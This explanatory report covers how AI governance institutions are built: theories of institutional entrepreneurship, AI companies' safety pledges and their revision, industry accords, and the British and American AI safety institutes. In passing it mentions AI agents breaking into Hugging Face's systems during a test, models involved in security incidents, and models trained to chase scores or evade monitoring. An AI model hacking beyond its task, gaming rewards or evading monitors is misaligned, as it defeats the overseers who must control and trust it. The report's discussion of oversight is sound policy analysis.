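# Who creates and reshapes AI governance institutions and rules

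## Institutions, the actors who build them, and what they need

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, company policies and public offices through which people try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Much of it is new, especially the part that covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. AI governance is made up of institutions, which are lasting bodies, rules or practices that organise how people and organisations behave, such as a ministry or the custom of queueing.

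Three kinds of institution have developed in response to the risks of frontier AI. Evaluation bodies assess these risks by testing models or examining developers' practices. Some are government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and others are private firms or nonprofits. Incident-reporting schemes collect accounts of events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. They include a volunteer database of press reports and a law that requires developers to notify an authority. Safety commitments are promises by AI companies about which dangerous capabilities they will look for in a model and what they will do if they find them.

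One party can seldom build an AI governance institution alone, because different groups hold the resources it needs. AI companies own the models that evaluators want to test, and they can benefit from predictable, workable rules or from a reputation for care. Researchers know how to design tests, and they want access to models and a say in policy. Nonprofits employ some of these researchers and depend on funders, who have their own views of which risks matter. Campaigners can draw public attention to a cause and make legislators lose support over how they vote. Legislators and government agencies can compel companies to act, but they may lack the staff to judge what to require.

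### From imitation to entrepreneurship

Sociologists who studied institutions in the late 1970s and early 1980s mostly wanted to know why organisations look so alike. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave the best-known answer in 1983 with institutional isomorphism, the process that makes organisations in the same environment grow similar. Sometimes a law or a powerful partner demands a certain form. Organisations also imitate respected bodies, especially when they are unsure of their own goals. Professionals with the same training also carry the same habits between employers. So if two governments set up AI institutes with similar names and duties, the similarity alone is poor evidence that each judged the design best.

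The theory explained change poorly. It attributed new institutions to outside shocks, as the review *The study of institutional entrepreneurship and its implications for transition studies* (Hoogstraaten, Frenken and Boon, 2020) recounts, and left little room for people who set out to build them. In 1988, DiMaggio argued that new institutions arise when organised actors with sufficient resources see in them "an opportunity to realize interests that they value highly". He called such actors institutional entrepreneurs. An institutional entrepreneur uses resources to create or change an institution in pursuit of an interest it values, which may be money or something else, such as a campaigner's interest in reducing deaths.

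Julie Battilana later narrowed the term with two conditions, which *A Framework on Institutional Entrepreneurships* restates. The actor must start a change that breaks with the existing template and must take an active part in carrying it out. A columnist who only proposes a licence for AI developers does not qualify.

Battilana, Leca and Boxenbaum (2009), in *How actors change institutions*, turned the idea into a process model. The process begins with two conditions that enable an actor to attempt change: the state of the field and the actor's social position. A field is the set of organisations and rules that make up a recognisable area of life. A crisis can unsettle its existing consensus, rival sets of rules can leave gaps to exploit, and actors who deviate face less punishment where few rules are settled. An actor's social position determines what resources it can obtain and whether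 others accept it as a legitimate agent of change.

The actor must then frame a vision. Someone who wants compulsory reporting of AI incidents might argue that developers repeat one another's mistakes because they keep failures private (a diagnosis), that a shared register would let them learn as airlines do (a remedy), and that the next failure could kill someone (a motive to act now). The comparison with airlines also helps, since people accept a new practice more readily when it resembles one they know. Finally, the actor must gather allies through argument, money, formal authority and personal connections, and keep them motivated long enough for the change to hold.

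The model's account of what entrepreneurs do fits the published cases better than its account of the conditions that enable them. Hoogstraaten and colleagues coded 153 cases from articles published between 2010 and mid-2019. Of these, 98% described the framing of a vision and 86% described the search for allies. The theory predicts more entrepreneurship where rules are weak, yet 59% of the cases came from fields with firmly settled rules and 27% from fields without them. That may just reflect what researchers find interesting. Only 51 cases had complete data on the five conditions the reviewers coded, so the case studies did not amount to a test of the model. The model is more useful as a list of things to look for than as a way of predicting who will succeed.

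### How insiders come to want change

If institutions shape what people want and can imagine, it is hard to explain how anyone formed by them comes to want something else. Hardy and Maguire write in *Institutional Entrepreneurship and Change in Fields*, a 2016 handbook survey, that powerful actors at the centre of a field have the means to change it but little reason to, while those at the edge have a reason but lack the means.

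Part of the answer is that few actors work within a single field. The chefs who created nouvelle cuisine were central figures in French cooking, with state honours and praise from Michelin, and many of them had picked up ideas in Japan. Canada's largest accounting firms tried to introduce a new kind of firm that would sell accounting, consulting and sometimes legal services together. They had seen other ways of working through their global clients, and their profession's norms constrained them less because they trained staff in-house. Fields also contain contradictions, and a person who faces two conflicting sets of expectations has reason to question both.

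Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty encourages actors to create and change institutions. One school holds that actors build institutions to reduce uncertainty. The sociologist Jens Beckert argued, by contrast, that rational actors break rules only when conditions are certain enough for them to work out whether they will benefit. Hardy and Maguire left the question open. It matters for AI because actors have been writing rules for systems whose future abilities nobody can forecast with much confidence.

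### Resources and legitimacy

The idea of institutional entrepreneurship rests on "sufficient resources", but the literature is often vague about what counts as a resource. Five kinds cover most of what the builders of AI institutions need. Money pays for staff and computing. Expertise is knowing how to test a model or draft a statute. Access is the ability to reach people and things that others control, for example to meet a minister or examine an unreleased model. Legal authority is the power to impose a decision on those who dislike it, and reputation is the standing that makes others listen. *The Resources of Institutional Entrepreneurs in Different Institutional Settings* (Rice, Koehrsen and Mattes, 2023) gives much the same list under broader labels: material, cultural, social, political and symbolic.

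Actors can trade one kind of resource for another. When the Canadian accounting firms moved into legal services, the bar associations did not challenge them, because they could not afford a long lawsuit against such a rich opponent. The firms' money had bought them a kind of acceptance, which lasted until the state passed a law ending the experiment.

Legitimacy is the judgement, made by those affected or watching, that a body or rule is rightful and deserves to be followed. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three forms. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, as when restaurant owners put up with hygiene inspectors because a good rating brings in customers. Moral legitimacy rests on approval, as when diners think it right that someone independent checks the kitchen. Cognitive legitimacy exists when an arrangement is so familiar that people no longer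 ask why it is there, as few do about restaurant inspectors. A new institution can win the pragmatic and moral kinds fairly quickly by serving people or persuading them, but cognitive legitimacy takes habit, and people have had little time to get used to a body founded in the past few years.

### A worked case: AIDS treatment in Canada

Maguire, Hardy and Lawrence (2004), in *Institutional Entrepreneurship in Emerging Fields*, studied two men, given the pseudonyms Roberts and Turner, who changed how drug companies dealt with people living with HIV/AIDS. Relations were volatile in the early 1990s. One company employee remembered the fear that activists would "come and chain themselves to our doors" after a wrong move. Some companies began to consult patients informally, and in October 1995 one of them called a meeting to set up an advisory board of its own.

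Roberts and Turner wanted a single board for the whole industry and were well placed to ask for one. Both were gay, HIV-positive and unpaid, and both held senior posts in organisations of people living with HIV, which gave them a standing among patients that healthy, salaried charity staff lacked. They also presented themselves as "treatment advocates", willing to work with industry, and so could attend company meetings that activists could not. This position between the two camps mattered because a new institution needed money, most of which the companies held, as well as the credibility and political access of the patients' organisations.

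They gave each side different reasons. Companies would no longer have to pay for ten separate boards. Advocates in fragile health would not have to attend ten sets of meetings, and patients' groups would choose their own representatives instead of having companies pick compliant ones. When argument failed, the two men bargained. Turner expected the organisations in Montreal, Toronto and Vancouver to object to equal seats for every province, since most patients lived in cities. He offered each of the three a guaranteed seat, and in return they accepted ten provincial seats. Similar deals brought in women, haemophiliacs, native Canadians and an activist group that might otherwise have attacked the project.

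The Canadian Treatment Advocates Council opened in February 1997. It reassured companies by publishing audited accounts and annual reports, and patients by filling its newsletters with activism. By 2000 it had funding from nine drug companies and the federal health department, with revenues above $330,000, and the researchers judged that companies would no longer consider launching an HIV drug in Canada without consulting patients. But the Canadian AIDS Society, until then the main national voice on treatment, became a non-voting observer, and AIDS service organisations got no membership.

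The council also took money from the companies it advised. Maguire and colleagues did not measure whether this funding softened its advice, and the council's record is mixed. It endorsed an advertising campaign that some of its company partners paid for, but two years later it concluded that advertising prescription drugs directly to consumers was a poor way to inform them. The study covers a single case, involving an unusual disease and an unusually political patient community. Two of the three researchers had ties to that community, one as a founder of an HIV/AIDS fundraising organisation and another as a facilitator of the early meetings. Still, the study shows how people with little money can build an institution that richer parties then pay for.

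### Central and peripheral actors

Rice and colleagues compared the 40 most-cited case studies of institutional entrepreneurship. They found that actors at the centre of a field, usually large organisations or their leaders, relied mainly on the staff, funds, contacts and formal powers that came with their organisation's position. Actors at the edge relied on resources open to anyone in the field, such as a publicly debated idea like sustainable development, and on personal resources, such as education, skill in persuasion or private networks. New fields have few resources of their own, so both kinds of actor had to bring them in from older fields. Peripheral actors often started the work in new fields, but organisations with more resources usually overtook them.

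If this holds for AI, a large developer or a government department should have influence mostly through its budget, staff and powers, while a small nonprofit should depend on ideas already in circulation and on the standing of its people. Small pioneers should also lose the lead as the field settles. But the evidence for this prediction is thin. Only seven of the 40 cases concern peripheral actors in new fields, and the reviewers chose cases by citation count. The Canadian AIDS study is one of the seven, so its good fit with the pattern is not independent confirmation.

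### The trouble with heroes

Critics have long complained that this literature credits institution-building to exceptional individuals. In *Institutional entrepreneurship*, Smets and Reihlen attribute this to the choice of cases. Early studies favoured outsiders and new fields, where there were few obstacles, and so overstated what a determined person can do. Selecting cases by outcome adds to the bias. Of the 153 cases that Hoogstraaten and colleagues coded, 87% were successes, and the 11 failures they examined showed no common cause. A trait found in every success may be just as common among people who tried and failed.

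The Canadian study is open to the same criticism. It counted 77 people who took part in some way and singled out two, Roberts and Turner, partly because other participants credited them. Yet by the study's own scoring, two others matched them on the nine attributes that conferred legitimacy but played much smaller parts. Position evidently helped, but something else, such as skill, energy or perhaps luck, determined who led.

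Later work spread the credit more widely. Rachel Carson questioned the use of the pesticide DDT in her 1962 book *Silent Spring*, but Hardy and Maguire attribute the end of its use in the United States to a ten-year struggle over countless scientific, legal and government texts, some of which gave her work meanings she never intended. However, Weik (2011), in *Institutional entrepreneurship and agency*, warned that collective versions of institutional entrepreneurship risk "describing everything until they describe nothing". A workable compromise is to continue naming particular actors and to ask each time who opposed them, whose help they needed and what would probably have happened without them.

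### Capture and decoupling

An institution that is founded successfully may still not serve the public. Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry or another special interest. Investment banks are an example of how an industry can attempt it. According to Smets and Reihlen, the banks hired former regulators and placed loyal employees in prominent political posts, and those people then helped make financial deregulation respectable. Such influence does not prove capture, because a company may give a regulator accurate information that leads to a better rule for everyone. To establish capture, an investigator has to show that the rule moved away from the public interest, and so needs some account of what the public interest required.

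Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's formally adopted policy and what it does. For example, an AI company might publish a careful safety framework and then release a model without running the tests the framework requires. Unlike capture, which concerns a rule's content, decoupling concerns conduct under the rule, so it can happen even when the rule is well written.

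## How AI companies make and revise safety commitments

Safety commitments are the easiest AI governance institutions to create, because a company can write one without a legislature or a partner, and it can revise one the same way. Developers have done both since 2023, and by the autumn of 2026 their leaders were arguing about whether to promise one another to slow down.

### The responsible scaling policy

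Most of these commitments follow a template that came from outside the companies. ARC Evals, a small team that tested language models for dangerous abilities at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, published it on 26 September 2023 after consulting several parties. The team became independent that December and renamed itself METR. *Responsible Scaling Policies* describes a policy in which a developer states which AI capabilities it can handle safely with its present safeguards, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or training more capable ones without better safeguards. The team also wanted outsiders to be able to verify that a company was keeping its policy, and wanted no changes to the policy in "a rushed or opaque way".

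ARC Evals had expertise but no power over AI companies. It could offer them a way to take the danger seriously without stopping work immediately, since they would have to hold back only if a model became too capable for their safeguards.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy in the same month. Anthropic (2026), looking back after two and a half years, describes the core of the policy as a set of if-then commitments. For instance, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It spelled out levels 2 and 3 and left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to know more by the time it needed them. Anthropic intended the policy to make safeguards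 a condition for launching its own models. It also hoped that rivals would publish similar policies, which would grow into industry standards or inform laws.

OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. OpenAI graded models from low to critical in several areas of risk and promised to release only those that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" and planned to test models often enough to notice when one was approaching them. Anthropic credits its own example for both frameworks. That is plausible, but the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, so imitation is hard to separate from official pressure.

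Some people who feared advanced AI wanted to halt its development rather than rely on responsible scaling policies (RSPs). In *RSPs are pauses done right* (October 2023), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that pause campaigners had no coherent policy, whereas an RSP lets a company train larger models only if evaluations show that this is appropriate. His argument depends on the evaluations producing clear results and on the company acting on them even when they are unwelcome.

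### Rules made by employees

Employees have to turn a company's published policies into changes in its products. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. They treat these employees as low-ranking institutional entrepreneurs, who want to change how a company makes product decisions but have no authority over the products. The employees therefore rely on personal relationships and existing procedures. One tactic known from earlier research is to add an ethics checklist to the company's ordinary privacy review. Once a practice works, the employees try to make it routine by writing it into release procedures and building tools that other teams can reuse.

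Ahlawat and colleagues found in interviews that product teams tended to listen when staff argued that regulation called for a change or that the change would improve the product. Harms that fitted neither argument were much harder to get fixed. Even where staff had established new practices, these were significantly disconnected from the direction of the products. The interviews record how staff see their own influence, and a product manager might describe it differently.

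The study suggests that the wording of a scaling policy matters to safety staff because, if the policy makes a safeguard a condition of launch, they no longer have to persuade each product team of its value. Anthropic says its policy worked somewhat like this. To meet the policy's level 3 standard, the company developed increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, to block material on chemical and biological weapons. It activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025.

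### Pledges that governments collected

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Tech Monitor's *White House secures AI safety commitment*, they agreed to test models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, invest in cybersecurity and develop watermarks for AI-generated content. The commitments applied mainly to future, more powerful models, so no company had to change a product it was already selling. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, according to ExecutiveBiz's *8 Companies Commit to White House's Responsible AI Development Efforts* (2023). Apple joined in 2024.

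The administration had no AI statute to enforce, and the commitments gave it a quick result. The companies gained a presidential endorsement, and nobody was assigned to inspect them. The closest substitute for inspection came in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. These agreements covered only two of the signatories. Zawya's *OpenAI and Anthropic to share AI models with US government* reported that the institute meant its tests to support the voluntary commitments.

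The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to the responsible scaling policy. Sixteen companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below their thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and had only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in the process.

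*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scores 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight White House commitments. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. For the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, though a company with a zero may guard its weights well without saying so publicly. Because the method measures what the public can confirm, it is a fair test of promises meant to earn public trust but a weaker test of what companies do.

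The best study of the Seoul promises, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., December 2025), graded the frameworks of the twelve companies that had issued one. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Most frameworks did not set a numerical limit on the risk the company would accept or specify which capabilities would make it pause development. The grades assume that AI developers should manage risk as safety-critical industries do, and a developer might object that nobody can yet quantify the risks. Even so, few companies had specified a point at which they would stop, which they had promised to do in Seoul.

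### The Frontier Model Forum

Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum develops common practices for testing and safeguards. It also worked with philanthropic donors to set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

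The forum lets rival companies warn each other about techniques for tricking their models, since a technique that works on one company's model often works on another's. It also lets the largest developers agree on definitions and methods before a regulator or a standards committee takes them up. The members pay for the forum and decide who may join, and it cannot punish a member that breaks a promise.

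### Why companies pledge

A pledge can help a company hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that when a candidate chooses the company because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He calls this effect a race to the top and says that customers and the media sometimes produce it too. The evidence is his own recollection, but his account fits a labour market in which a small number of researchers can choose among a few rich employers. It also implies that a pledge loses its effect if researchers stop believing it.

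Companies may also make pledges in the hope of delaying or shaping laws. In April 2026 OpenAI published policy ideas that included auditing and incident reporting. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune, for *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), that some of these were good ideas, but he also pointed to OpenAI executives' efforts on behalf of Leading the Future, a political committee that lobbies for industry-friendly policies. Other critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". A company that wants mild rules can propose some rules while campaigning against others. Pledges have not prevented legislation entirely, since California and New York now require large developers to publish frameworks of the kind that Anthropic first wrote voluntarily.

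The third motive is competition. A company that spends months on safeguards loses ground to one that does not, so it has reason to want the same rules for everyone. The Rundown AI (2026) noted that OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Such a clause protects a careful company from being undercut, but it also means that the least careful developer can lead others to loosen their rules.

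A company can revise its pledge alone because nobody else is a party to it. Changing a contract requires the other party's consent, and changing a statute requires a legislative majority, but changing a pledge requires at most the approval of the company's own board. American consumer law may set an outer limit. Londono (2026) pointed out in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the Federal Trade Commission might punish companies for breaking the promises they made at the White House in 2026. If so, the law gives a company a reason to amend an inconvenient promise before breaking it.

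### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The original policy said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the company's ability to follow its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The new version drops this requirement and separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

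Several demanding safeguards moved from the first category to the second. One of them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was RAND Security Level 4, a high standard for protecting model weights. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had in place and added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards", which it distinguishes from hard commitments. It will also publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. Anthropic's models did not yet trigger that review at the time, though the company was running pilots.

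Anthropic gave three reasons. First, tests had not produced the clear answers that if-then rules need. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth and had not taken the action that Anthropic had counted on. Third, no single company could meet the requirements at the highest levels. RAND, a research institute, had judged its top standard for securing model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. One executive was blunter about the commercial pressure, telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are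 blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had explicitly said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A critic discussing the piece on the forum LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional on what rivals did, and that the text read as unconditional. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all such commitments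 worthless.

Karnofsky is right about what the old policy allowed, but the critics have a good case about what it led people to expect. The expectation mattered more, because a pledge helps a company recruit and influence rivals only if people think the company will keep it when doing so becomes difficult. Anthropic avoided decoupling its practice from its promise by changing the promise, which is more honest but leaves the public with the same protection as if the promise had never existed. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that the policy was always for show, since Anthropic built the level 3 safeguards even though they cost money.

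### Amodei's call to slow down

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test of their hacking skills. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by early September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

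Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a slowdown. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how stronger ones might go wrong. He came to favor a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might, within 6 to 12 months, be able to take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government support because the law makes some forms of coordination between competitors difficult. Democratic governments would also seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

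Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised evaluators similar access. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Neither accepted a specific limit.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. His point has force even if Amodei is sincere, because limiting the rate of progress keeps every company roughly in its current position, which benefits the leader. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. However, Anthropic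 took on one obligation before any rival had agreed to match it. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reported that the company later delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, although by then its scaling policy no longer contained the promise to pause.

### The White House accord

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the next commitment to a conversation about AI regulation between Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who sat next to each other at a state dinner in late September. Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia about principles that the large AI companies could all accept. He circulated a draft and Huang helped recruit the other companies, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big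 Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). On 29 September President Trump signed the pledge with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI.

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the one-page text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they hack systems in unintended ways
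- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that it has no legal force and that the chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting without signing it.

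The accord adopted Amodei's idea of outside scrutiny but left out his limit on speed. The omission suited companies that were behind and wanted to catch up, and presumably Nvidia, which sells the chips that other companies train on. The third layer added little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised to work more closely with outside evaluators. Londono noted that each company picks its own auditor and that the government's role is unclear. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators warned that their science is immature and that they are in a weak position when dealing with the companies.

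The September text had no dates. In December the six companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### A ceiling measured in perplexity

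OpenAI's leaders wanted a limit on capability, which requires a way to measure it. On 22 November Pachocki proposed perplexity in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. If the tokens that actually came next had probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, the model's loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i$$

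and its perplexity is $e^L$ when the logarithm is natural. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a better model would score lower.

On OpenAI's main test data, loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. Pachocki argued that new abilities tend to appear as loss falls, although nobody can predict which, and that developers should therefore agree on a level they will not pass until they can monitor models better, for example with a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued more broadly for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient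 safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman also complained that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other labs kept comparable standards.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December with his company's loss figures. He objected that loss describes pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, which comes later and rewards the model for solving tasks, can make it far more capable while barely changing its loss. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of an index by the research group Epoch AI.

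| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan added that developers could game the measure, and that limiting only pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki had already listed weaknesses of perplexity, including that it doesn't capture later training and that it is hard to compare across labs that use different data.

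The figures only partly support the view that each company in the dispute is defending its own strengths. A ceiling lets followers catch up with the leader, so it would help OpenAI if Anthropic is ahead. But OpenAI's recent progress has come largely from better pretraining, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, and a limit on loss would now restrict exactly that. OpenAI also gave its competitors useful information by publishing the curve. Kaplan argued against a loss ceiling even though it might have been convenient for Anthropic. The company's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same loss while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140, so the rule would not have captured any of that improvement.

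His alternatives would spread the burden differently among companies. He favours capability benchmarks taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and a delay before a company uses a new model internally to build the next one. The delay would be hardest on companies whose models already do much of their research, including Anthropic. He also wants auditors working inside each company. Anthropic has already begun to accept this, so the requirement would demand more of rivals that have not. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki named no first limit and no date for OpenAI's plan. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he also did not specify who would verify that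 a lab had stayed below the limit.

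## How governments build evaluation bodies and change their purpose

A company's promise to test for dangerous abilities, or to stay below a ceiling, is more credible if outsiders can check it. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies that test frontier models. The British and American bodies set the pattern of a small technical team inside the government, with no power to demand access to a model or stop its release. Such a team needs cooperation from the companies it tests and continued support from the politicians it works for.

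### Britain's taskforce

The British institute began as a temporary team. In April 2023 the government of Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. Sunak and Chloe Smith, then technology secretary, chose Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth was a technology investor who had just published an essay urging companies to slow the race towards superhuman AI. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur, helped prepare the summit at Bletchley Park. The team became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when the summit met (Araujo, Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024).

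The taskforce hired from universities and from the companies whose models it would test. Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Jade Leung came from OpenAI, and Yarin Gal and Christopher Summerfield came from Oxford. By the autumn of 2024 the institute had dozens of researchers, far more than any similar body.

Britain obtained models by asking companies for them. In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access for safety research, though no law required them to. Araujo and colleagues define the first institutes as government bodies with technical staff, a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. Relying on voluntary access let Britain start within months, without waiting for Parliament, but it also left each company free to refuse or set terms. Some analysts worried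 that an institute so close to industry might lose its impartiality.

### From safety to security

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that succeeded Sunak's, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He directed it towards serious risks with security implications, such as AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had concentrated on weapons and cyberattacks from the start, and critics had already complained that it neglected fairness. The new remit therefore cut little of its existing testing and mainly ruled out work it might otherwise have taken on.

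In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, after OpenAI and Anthropic models had been involved in security incidents during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) justified the wider package partly as a way to give investors the confidence to build in Britain. The technology industry's trade body, techUK, had asked for the money. Its *Budget Bytes* called the increase "a welcome win" and praised the institute as a source of technical expertise and international influence.

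The British government is now setting up other security bodies alongside the institute. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reported that the same budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. A new biosecurity initiative will receive £165 million of public money, plus up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK. The government will therefore depend on these two companies for a large research programme while another government body tests their models.

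The best public evidence of the institute's work is in the documents that companies publish when they release a model. OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found, according to Transformer's summer 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The companies chose what to publish, so these lists may leave out disagreements, but they show that voluntary access has given the institute enough time with models to find real flaws. The institute also has connections in government through its work with the National Cyber Security Centre and through Leung, its chief technology officer, who is also the prime minister's adviser on AI.

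### An American institute on spare change

Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. The Biden administration put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025) is an insider's account by Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the institute from April 2024 until the last days of the Biden presidency.

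Congress never authorised or funded the institute in that period. The Commerce Department paid for it with what Reich calls "couch change" left over in its budget. One of Reich's qualifications was that the government did not have to pay him. Stanford paid his salary, which American law allows universities and foundations to do for full-time federal employees. Araujo and colleagues put the institute's funding at $10 million and its staff at around a dozen, while Reich remembers a summer retreat of 20 to 25 people.

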